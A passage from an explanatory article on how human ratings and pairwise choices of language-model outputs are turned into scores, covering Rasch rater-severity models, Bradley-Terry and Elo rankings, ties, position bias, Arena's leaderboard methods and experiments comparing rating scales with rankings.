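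The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, and its unit is the logit. At 0 logits the two scores are equally likely. On the right side:

- Output quality is what the researcher wants to know, free of the other three influences.
- Criterion difficulty is higher for criteria on which outputs rarely earn high scores.
- Rater severity is higher for harsher raters.
- The category threshold is higher where the step up to score k is harder to earn, for instance if raters are reluctant to give a 7.

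Suppose a summary has a quality of 2 logits, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is also 0.5. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, so a 6 is as likely as a 5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the sum is 2, so a 6 is about 7.4 times as likely as a 5. Under the model, a 5 from the harsh rater can therefore indicate much the same quality as a 6 from the lenient one.

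The model treats scores as ordinal because each step has its own threshold. It compares neighbouring scores, whereas ordered logit compares all scores above a threshold with all those below it.

A more flexible version gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can capture centrality. A rater who avoids both 1 and 7 gives a 1 only to a dreadful summary and a 7 only to a superb one, so that rater's thresholds are far apart. Neither version has a term for halo. Both assume that once the terms on the right are known, a rater's score for accuracy doesn't help predict the same rater's score for coherence. In a simulation in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, a model that ignored halo misestimated the criteria and the raters' severity, but not the performances.

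### Why raters must overlap

The model can separate quality from severity only if raters' assignments overlap. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a help page from a maker of Rasch software, gives an example in which separate pairs of judges rate separate groups of people. Betty gets the highest score, but a researcher can't tell from the data whether she was the most able or had the most lenient judges. This is because adding 1 to both the quality of everyone in her group and the severity of her judges leaves every predicted score the same.

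The overlap can be indirect. If the first rater shares some outputs with the second, and the second shares others with the third, the model can compare all three. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* allows such reduced plans, though they make the estimates less precise. For robust estimates, it recommends 30 observations of each rater, output and criterion, and at least 10 of each score on the scale.

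*Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that even under a good plan, raters who should keep changing partners may not do so, and it advises researchers to start the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive. Once data collection is over, researchers can connect separate groups of raters only by making an assumption, for example that both groups were equally severe on average.

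### Adjusting OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings of news summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They argue that AI developers may need such corrections more than testing companies do. Developers' rater pools are often smaller and less well trained, so a few unusual raters can have a large effect.

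In the OpenAI data, 15 trained raters scored summaries for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources: human writers, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article, and 17 language-model configurations.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give 639 as the number of summaries in one place and the number of articles in another. It must be the number of articles. The data contain 6,312 records, and OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the description published with the data, shows that each record holds one rater's four scores for one summary. If there were only 639 summaries, each would have about ten records, but many summaries had only one rater and only 371 had two or more.

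For those 371 summaries, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. Most raters seldom gave low scores and often gave a 7, particularly for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to this skew. They acknowledge that the summaries may have been good or that raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart.

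Most raters had a severity close to zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also showed strong centrality. The paper also identifies the three severe raters as the ones whose scores didn't cluster at 7. The model measures severity only against the other raters, so it can't show whether these three were too harsh or the others overlooked faults.

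The adjustment changed the order of the systems. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, which has 11 billion parameters and had been trained on news summaries. Second was a model with 6.7 billion parameters, also trained on news summaries, and third was a model of the same size trained with human feedback on Reddit posts. After the adjustment, the third model and a smaller one trained with human feedback ranked above T5, the other news model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the raters who scored the larger human-feedback model were severe and that rater 10 kept to the middle of the scale.

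This new order is meaningful only if all the systems' adjusted scores are on one scale, and they probably are not. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each system. As Betty's example shows, a Rasch model determines only differences, so each fit needs an arbitrary zero. Shin and colleagues, for instance, set both average quality and average severity to zero.

Suppose each fit sets the average severity of that system's raters to zero. If one system's raters have severities of 1 and 2 logits on a common scale, and another system's raters have −2 and −1, separate fits would turn both pairs into −0.5 and 0.5. The 3-logit difference in average severity would then count as a difference in quality, which is the bias the adjustment was meant to remove.

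Sachdeva and Boudol faced the same problem when they compared a scale fitted to people's answers with one fitted to language models' answers. They shifted one scale by a constant so that a question common to both had the same difficulty. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no such step. They tried a single model with an added term for the system but could not estimate it. This is unsurprising because each summary belongs to only one system, so raising a system's quality by one logit and lowering all its summaries by one logit changes no prediction.

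Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes how to resolve this kind of ambiguity by fixing each group's average at zero, so that differences between groups have to appear in the group's own term. It would be simpler to fit one model to all the summaries without a system term, then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries.

The way raters were assigned is another reason to doubt that removing severity changed the order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that most raters evaluated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If so, every system had much the same mix of raters, severity would largely cancel in the raw averages, and removing it should hardly have changed the order. This can't be true of every article, since 639 × 19 is 12,141 and there are only 6,312 records. But the closer it is to being true, the more likely it is that the new order came from the fitting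 method.

There is also little data for fitting the statistical model to each system separately. Each system has about 332 records, or some 22 per rater if the raters shared the work equally, and the model has to estimate six thresholds for each rater, although low scores are rare. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. Their evidence that trained raters used the same scale differently is fairly convincing, because several raters were harsh or lenient across many systems. Their claim that the models trained with human feedback were best needs support from a joint analysis of all the systems.

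### What remains after removing severity

Another Rasch analysis, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), did include all its systems in each model. It used SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 fairly small language models, with at most 14 billion parameters, do the same. They fitted one Rasch model to all the human ratings and another to all the language models' ratings, then correlated the two sets of quality estimates, which don't need to share a zero point for this comparison.

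The correlation was only 0.37. Excluding language models with fewer than 7 billion parameters raised it to 0.41, and also excluding the crowdworkers raised it to 0.69. Since the analysis had already adjusted for raters' severity, the crowdworkers must have differed from the experts in other ways too.

Cong and colleagues then measured how far each score was from the model's prediction, and called a judgement hard if the average gap was above the median for that group of raters. People found coherence hardest, with 57% of judgements hard, compared with 35% for the language models. Consistency was hard in 51% of cases for people and 75% for the language models. The two groups' gaps for the same summary and criterion correlated only weakly (0.15), so a case that is easy for a person can be hard for a language model.

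Cong and colleagues acknowledge that large gaps can come from disagreement between raters or from a poorly fitting model. But coherence also had the lowest kappa of any criterion in the OpenAI data. If raters still disagree about coherence after an adjustment for severity, it is probably partly because they differ on what makes a text coherent.

### Do raters keep the criteria apart?

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, looked for a halo effect across 18 criteria. They took 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and recruited 124 crowdworkers to read and score them from 1 to 5 while imagining themselves as the person looking for a film. After excluding seven crowdworkers for poor-quality work, they had 1,053 sets of scores, about five per conversation.

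| Criterion | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 7 raters for accuracy and about 22 for humanness, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. But everyone in these conversations was human, so the transcripts probably differed little in humanness. Reliability might therefore be much higher with a mixture of good and bad chatbots.

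Müller and colleagues also report a simpler coefficient that is zero for 17 of the 18 criteria, and they attribute the zeros to differences in severity. But both coefficients count such differences as error, so by the paper's formulas the two should be nearly equal. The zeros more likely come from a fault in the estimation.

To test whether raters judged the criteria separately, Müller and colleagues averaged the scores for each conversation and correlated the criteria with one another. Thirteen of the 18 criteria fell into three groups. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to buy were the most closely related. The second group was accuracy, usefulness, understanding, response quality, ease of use and transparency, and the third was user control, adaptability and attentiveness. Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and adequacy of interaction fell outside these groups.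 Müller and colleagues conclude that raters mostly recorded one overall impression, and call this a pronounced halo effect.

High correlations alone do not prove a halo effect. *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* distinguishes true halo, where the criteria are actually related, from illusory halo, where the rater's overall impression makes them seem related. Ratings of film recommendations may show true halo, since accurate recommendations probably are more useful and more satisfying. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), the more common statistics for halo are the average correlation between criteria and the spread of one performance's scores across criteria. Neither can distinguish the two kinds of halo.

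The same ambiguity affects the OpenAI data. Cronbach's alpha for the four criteria averaged 0.85 across the systems, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish take this as support for treating the criteria as measures of a single quality. But alpha would also be high if raters let one impression decide all four scores.

Low correlations can also mislead, because noise weakens them. If raters' errors on different criteria were independent, the averages for humanness and satisfaction could correlate at no more than √(0.41 × 0.69), or 0.53, even if the two criteria measured the same thing. Humanness may seem more distinct than it is. The evidence that novelty is distinct is stronger, because its reliability of 0.59 equals that of user control, which did group with other criteria.

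A better test would have different people score different criteria. If accuracy and satisfaction correlated strongly when one person scored both, but only weakly when two people scored one each, that would suggest illusory halo. Sunkavalli tried something similar with language models that scored essays, and found that requesting each criterion separately roughly halved the halo, measured as the correlation between criteria that remained after a Rasch adjustment. Human raters remember the scores they have just given, so putting each criterion on its own page would probably help less than assigning the criteria to different people.

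## How forced choices become scores

A forced choice avoids many of these habits because the rater never scores an output. A researcher who wants scores has to calculate them from many choices. Most methods for doing so go back to an idea that the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927.

### From noisy impressions to a scale

Thurstone supposed that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next. In a comparison, whichever option happens to make the better impression wins:

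A beats B if quality of A + noise in A > quality of B + noise in B

Equally good outputs each win half the time, and upsets become rarer as the gap in quality grows. How quickly they become rarer depends on the shape of the noise. Thurstone used the normal distribution. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that in effect replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which looks almost the same and makes the arithmetic easier:

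probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Dividing the probability that A wins by the probability that it loses gives the odds:

odds of A over B = e^(score of A − score of B)

Score differences add along a chain of comparisons, so odds multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. Thurstone's normal curve gives 91%.

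This rule leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that n systems have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, which the Bradley–Terry model replaces with n − 1 free numbers. For 129 language models, that means 128 numbers instead of 8,256.

Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

gap in Elo points = 400 × log10(odds)

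Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191 points, so A is 191 points above B and 382 above C. Only gaps between scores are meaningful on this scale. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a competitor rated 1600 is not twice as strong as one rated 800, because the zero is arbitrary.

Elo's original system updates ratings after every game by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected result. With K = 32, a favourite with a 75% chance of winning gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a defeat. Final ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the games. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

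### Testing the prediction

Votes between A and C can refute the 90% prediction. Suppose they meet 1,000 times and A wins only 800. The sampling error of that win rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so if the two 75% figures are equally well established, no set of three scores can fit all the results. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, in general, the log odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons for scores to fit. Votes from Arena violate this condition by more than sampling noise can explain.

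Using 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that the stronger of two related language models tends to win more often than their results against other models predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with a predicted 60.3%. Across many such pairs, the logarithm of the odds was 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of one model, 1.26 times between sizes of one generation and 1.12 times between other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%.

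Thurstone's idea explains why. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one has a typo. A rater's opinion of the rest affects both impressions equally and cancels out, so nearly everyone picks the one without the typo. The basic Bradley-Terry model assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison, so it would estimate a large gap in quality. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of answers with similar wording produced more lopsided votes.

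Correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version will beat the old one, because the scores are least accurate for that comparison. That developer should count direct votes between the two versions.

Xing describes a worse failure, in which the fitted scores put one system above a better one that beats it directly. Suppose each pair meets 100 times:

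| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | – | 55 | 60 | 115 |
| System B | 45 | – | 90 | 135 |
| System C | 40 | 10 | – | 50 |

When all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores follow total wins, so B ranks first even though A beats both B and C. Xing attributes this to raters' limited attention. Raters may see at once that B is tidier than C but overlook that A is more accurate than either. A win rate near 50% can mean that two outputs are about equally good, or that they differ in an important way that is hard to notice, and the votes alone don't show which.

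### What a comparison gains and loses

Since a rater's severity cancels within a comparison, changes in severity over time cancel too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of language models that stayed the same throughout. Voters could choose the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when the data were densest.

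The same voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters are identified by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Chen and colleagues found that the rise was not explained by harder prompts or changes to the website, as far as they could measure these. Ratings of these models would probably have fallen too, and someone comparing old ratings with new ones might have concluded that the models had got worse.

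If Arena had recorded only winners, nobody could have seen that users were finding fewer answers acceptable, because a forced choice doesn't record whether either answer is acceptable. A Bradley-Terry score can't show this either. The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every system's score doesn't change them.

A forced choice also doesn't record how much better the winner is. Many choices together give a win rate, but a win rate depends on how reliably people notice a difference as well as how much that difference matters to them, as in the typo example.

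### Graded answers

Researchers can recover some of the missing information by asking how strong the preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers left out an option for equally good responses because they wanted raters to look for small differences. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", covered pairs too bad to compare.

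The strength of a preference can help in training. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these choices, counting a "much better" three times as heavily as a "slightly better" raised accuracy on a standard test from 91.5% to 92.7%. Another method, which required a larger gap in reward for a stronger preference, left accuracy at 91.5%, so the benefit depends on how developers use the strength ratings.

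Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer also brings back some problems of rating scales. A rater's severity still cancels out, but one rater's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", and a cautious rater can stay near the middle. Quadratic-weighted kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Such filtering may give cleaner training data, but the higher kappa is weak evidence that the raters were reliable, because selecting similar preferences raises agreement however carelessly people judged.

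### Ties

Suppose raters can't tell the outputs apart in 40% of pairs and guess, while on the other 60% they agree nine times out of ten:

overall agreement = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74

If each side wins about half the time, kappa is 0.80 for the distinguishable pairs but only 0.48 overall. Fairly consistent raters can therefore agree only 74% of the time when many of the outputs are similar.

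A tie button should help if raters agree on when a difference is too small to count. If everyone pressed it for exactly the indistinguishable pairs, agreement would rise to 94%. But if each rater independently pressed it for only half of those pairs and guessed on the rest, overall agreement would be 69%, lower than without the button.

A tie button can reduce agreement considerably. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, had crowdworkers judge which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. Fleiss' kappa was 0.498 without a tie option and 0.253 with one, equivalent to raw agreement of roughly 75% and 51%. Workers used the tie option in 39% of judgements. The study tested search results, but raters comparing chatbot answers also have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

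Raters can also choose "tie" to avoid reading the answers, since a tie is hard to prove wrong. Conversely, in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, people picked a winner in 53% of comparisons where they had marked both answers as containing invented facts. That may be reasonable if one answer was less bad, but it doesn't show that the winner was usable.

Researchers often count a tie as half a win for each side. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this method for Arena in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. In three public Arena datasets, 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Ties were about 35% more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, but were only weakly related to how close the two systems' ratings were. When Tang and colleagues updated ratings only after decisive votes, predictions of later votes improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system,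 even though those votes included ties.

Davidson's model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, gives ties a term of their own. With d as the score gap and v as the general tendency to tie, the three outcomes have these relative weights:

A wins: e^(d/2)  B wins: e^(−d/2)  tie: v

If A's odds are 3 to 1 and v is 1, A wins 52% of votes, B wins 17% and 30% are ties. The model still puts A 191 Elo points ahead. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 67% of the total and shrinks its lead to 127 points.

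### Circular preferences and the number of pairs

A rater may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This kind of cycle can occur because the rater is careless or switches between criteria. For example, A may be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C shorter than A. Cycles can also appear when every rater is consistent. If three raters rank the outputs from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then a two-to-one majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bradley-Terry would give all three outputs the same score, so the scores would not show the disagreement.

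The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith devised a measure of consistency based on the number of circular triples, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies to rankings by language models:

consistency = 1 − circular triples / largest possible number of circular triples

The largest possible number of circles is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of outputs n, and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. Five outputs allow at most five circles, so one circle gives a consistency of 0.8. These formulas don't apply to data with ties. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that allowing ties raises the maximum for four outputs from two inconsistent triples to four.

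Studies often report the share of triples without a circle (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A). It was 96.2% of 892 triples in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), where people compared arguments, and 96% in Hui and Berberich's experiment without ties. Both figures are far above chance, but choosing at random would already give 75%. When Hui and Berberich allowed ties, only 75% of triples were consistent, and the failures were concentrated among triples with two or more ties. Some of these failures are to be expected, because a rater may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C.

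High consistency says nothing about validity. A rater who always picks the longer answer will never produce a circle.

If preferences form few circles, researchers don't have to compare every pair. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 outputs, but if preferences are consistent, an efficient sorting method needs on the order of n × log2(n) comparisons, or about 660. Bradley-Terry can also use indirect comparisons, provided a chain of comparisons links all the systems. In the Arena data that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs had at least 50 decisive votes.

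Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) note in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* that a system's win rate depends on its opponents. Simple win rates therefore don't work with such incomplete data, because a system that has met only weak opponents will look better than it is.

### Left or right

If raters favour one side of the screen, they give an unfair advantage to systems that appear there more often. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger language models may have produced more of the second responses, which would explain both this preference and the higher helpfulness scores raters had given those responses.

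Placing responses in random order separates a preference for a response from a preference for its position. In the human data used by *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. That rules out a sizeable average position bias, but some people could still favour the first position while others favour the second. *PARIKSHA* tested this more directly by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped, and human choices were over 90% consistent on average.

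Position can still matter in some settings. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the answer on the left. The users had come to chat rather than to compare, so perhaps some of them clicked the first answer to move on, although Arena doesn't give a reason or say how large the effect is. It now estimates the bias as an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model:

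log-odds that the left answer wins = score of left − score of right + advantage of the left side

Randomly placing systems on the left or right keeps a bias towards one side from favouring any system, but careless votes still add noise and pull win rates towards 50%. If 10% of voters always click left, a system that would otherwise win 75% of the time wins only 72.5%.

### Raters who guess and raters who reread

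Some researchers estimate how reliable each rater is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. Aczel and colleagues, who first released their method in October 2025, assume that rater r makes an informed judgement with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

probability that r picks A over B = q × Bradley-Terry probability + (1 − q) × 1/2

The method starts with rough values for the scores and for each rater's q. It then calculates how likely each vote is to be informed, uses the results to update the scores and q values, and repeats until the values barely change. Suppose a rater has a q of 0.8 and the current scores give A a 90% chance of winning an informed vote. A vote for A is then 88% likely to be informed and a vote for B 44%, so the vote for B counts about half as much.

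Guessing can also make the chain rule fail. If every rater has a q of 0.8, and so guesses 20% of the time, a one-step win rate of 75% becomes 70% and a two-step win rate of 90% becomes 82%. Under Bradley-Terry, two steps of 70% should give 84%.

This approach judges raters by how well they fit the scores, which come mostly from other raters. An expert who spots errors that everyone else misses will often vote against the favourite and may get a low q. Weighting should work best when the main problem is inattention, and it could make results worse when a knowledgeable minority disagrees with the rest. Aczel and colleagues report that weighting gave more robust rankings than an unweighted model. Aczel and Theis worked for a company that sells rankings and rater-quality checks based on such models and that funded one of the datasets.

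In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded annotators' attention directly instead of inferring it from votes. They showed 300 crowdworkers a prompt and two blurred responses, and the workers had to move the mouse over the text to read it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. Workers reread at least one part of the text in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing (38% of trials, against 25% for the rejected one). Among those who reread anything, 74% read the chosen response last.

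De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. The last response a person reads may also gain an advantage, and mouse movements can't show whether the decision or the rereading came first. People who reread responses agreed with others more often, but agreement was lower when people read for a long time or switched often between sections. Asking raters to spend more time might not help, because difficult pairs probably cause both the slow reading and the disagreement.

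Raters also tended to skip the later parts of responses, even though the responses averaged only about 140 words. Many current chatbot answers are far longer. An error near the end of a long answer is a good example of Xing's important but hidden difference, and a vote by a rater who never reached the error counts as much as any other.

### From votes to ranks on Arena

Arena first removes some votes. According to its changelog, it limits how often very common prompts count, which excludes about 10% of votes, and it drops conversations in which users try to find out which language model is answering. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

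Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes. Some pairs of systems appear much more often than others, so Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy updated in April 2026, says that this keeps scores unbiased however Arena chooses the pairs. That holds only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Where the model fails, as it does for closely related systems, a system's score can depend on which opponents it meets and how much weight those votes get.

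Every score has a confidence interval, and systems whose intervals overlap can share a rank. Arena lists a system after at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. With 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, the 95% interval extends about 21 Elo points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap, like the one between seventh and tenth place in November 2026, Arena would need around 240,000 votes directly comparing the two systems.

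This uncertainty also means that testing several variants and reporting only the best score can inflate a model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for undisclosed private testing and selective reporting. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest score. That score will be about 17 points too high on average, through luck alone. Arena still lets companies test several variants, but it now marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its public release. The new votes should reduce the error.

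The last step is the adjustment for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that Arena adds terms for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The length term uses the relative difference:

length difference = (length of left − length of right) / (length of left + length of right)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The model uses the votes to estimate a weight for each feature, which reflects how much that feature helps an answer win. If the weight for length were 0.4, an answer three times as long as an otherwise equal one would win 55% of the time. The adjusted score excludes this advantage, which is worth about 35 Elo points.

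Length had by far the largest effect of the features Li and colleagues tested. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading systems of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboards, includes the same kind of adjustment. In August 2025, however, Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model, without the adjustment, the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

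Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, for instance when they explain their reasoning step by step. If voters prefer such answers for the explanation, adjusting for length removes credit that the system deserved. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length alone, which would require showing voters long and short answers with the same substance.

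## Experiments comparing ratings with choices

Many researchers prefer forced choices because saying which of two answers is better seems easier than putting a number on either. If they are right, choices should be more reliable than ratings. Researchers also tend to assume that both formats lead to the same conclusion about which system is better, so they can use whichever is cheaper or less noisy. These claims need separate tests, because choices could be more reliable than ratings and still lead to a different conclusion.

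A fair test of ratings against choices has people judge the same outputs on the same criterion in both formats. Such tests are rare, although both formats are common. Of the 95 human evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019 that Steen and Markert surveyed, 43 used Likert ratings and 32 used comparisons or rankings. Most of the tests that compare the two formats involved systems that are now obsolete, but their findings about people's judgements may well still hold.

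### Ranking helped with coherence but not with repetition

In their own experiment, Steen and Markert used 100 news articles and five summaries of each, four from summarisation systems and one written by a person. Crowdworkers either scored each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked an article's five summaries from best to worst, without ties. They judged coherence in one task and repetition in another. Each task had 60 raters, with three per article, and no rater saw more than five articles.

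| | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, ranking | Split-half reliability, ratings | Split-half reliability, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ranking nearly doubled alpha for coherence. Some of that gain is automatic, because a rater's severity doesn't affect rankings. Split-half reliability gives a fairer comparison, because every rater judged all five systems and severity cancels out in both formats. Split-half reliability rose from 0.96 with ratings to 0.98 with ranking. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ratings would need about twice as many judgements to reach 0.98.

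Ratings were more reliable than rankings for repetition, and ranking would need almost twice as many judgements to be as reliable. Most of the scores were 7s, meaning no repetition. Two raters who notice nothing wrong with a summary both give it a 7, but in a ranking without ties they have to order flawless summaries arbitrarily. If four of the five summaries are flawless and both raters put the flawed one last, the correlation between their rankings will average only 0.5. If all five are flawless, it will average zero. Steen and Markert suggest this explanation, and some of their raters reported that the summaries were hard to rank because they contained so little repetition.

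Ranking also took less time than rating, so for coherence it ordered the systems more accurately per minute of work. For repetition, it was less efficient at first but became as efficient as rating when raters spent more time.

Current language models rarely repeat themselves or write incoherent sentences, so raters who judge them on such basic criteria will often see several flawless outputs. Forbidding ties then adds noise. Allowing ties is not a complete solution, since a tie option lowered agreement in Hui and Berberich's experiment on web pages. When most outputs are flawless, it may be better to ask raters about a more demanding criterion.

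### Best-worst scaling and RankME

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found a clear advantage for choices, but their raters judged words and short phrases rather than the outputs of a system. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 terms were. In one format, twenty people scored each term from −4 to 4. In the other, people saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A simple count turned these choices into scores:

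score = share of times chosen as most positive − share of times chosen as most negative

Both formats used about 64,000 answers. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term, whereas the rating scale needed ten.

But each answer in best-worst scaling requires reading four terms and making two choices. If that takes more than about 3.3 times as long as one rating, the method no longer saves time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort. Reading four chatbot answers can take several minutes, compared with a couple of seconds for four words.

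The difference in reliability was much larger for 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong". Their split-half reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. A likely reason for the gap is that people can't decide whether "nothing wrong" deserves a 1 or a 2, but can easily see that it is less positive than "very happy". The phrases are also all mildly positive, which lowers reliability in both formats but doesn't explain the gap between them.

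RankME, which made ratings more consistent for Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, combines rating with comparison. Raters see several outputs for the same input and give each one a number on an open-ended scale, relative to a standard. In a version for chatbots in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), the standard had a score of 100 and raters could give each of three answers a score from 0 to 999. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) says that continuous scales allow more nuanced judgements and that relative ranking makes them more reliable. Because RankME introduces both at once, its results don't show how much of the improvement comes from comparing outputs.

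A more consistent method also can't separate systems that are nearly equal. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) used RankME to evaluate 21 systems in a competition to turn structured data into sentences. The organisers collected 4,239 rankings of five outputs each for naturalness and 2,979 for overall quality, but could still divide the systems into only five groups on each criterion. The largest group contained 13 systems for naturalness and 11 for quality.

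### Chatbot conversations and animated gestures

For chatbots, the evidence is less favourable to choices. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had experienced annotators judge 400 conversations between students and four chatbots of the time. The annotators used four methods:

- They rated whole conversations from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including consistency, relevance and overall quality.
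- They rated every chatbot message on the same criteria.
- They said which of two conversations was better on each criterion, or "neither" if they couldn't tell.
- They answered yes-or-no questions about every chatbot message, for instance whether it contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier. Finch and colleagues call this method ABC-Eval.

Agreement was similar for ratings and comparisons of conversations, although it was higher for comparisons on overall quality. Most of the yes-or-no questions had higher agreement than either. The annotators who answered them had first practised on three conversations with feedback and passed a test, which may partly explain this. Still, asking a narrower question seems to have increased agreement more than switching from ratings to choices.

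Comparisons detected fewer differences between the chatbots than ratings did. Four chatbots form six pairs, so across the eight criteria there were 48 possible differences. With 32 conversations per chatbot, ratings of whole conversations showed 18 statistically significant differences and ratings of single messages showed 26. Comparisons showed 6, with 32 pairs of conversations for each pair of chatbots.

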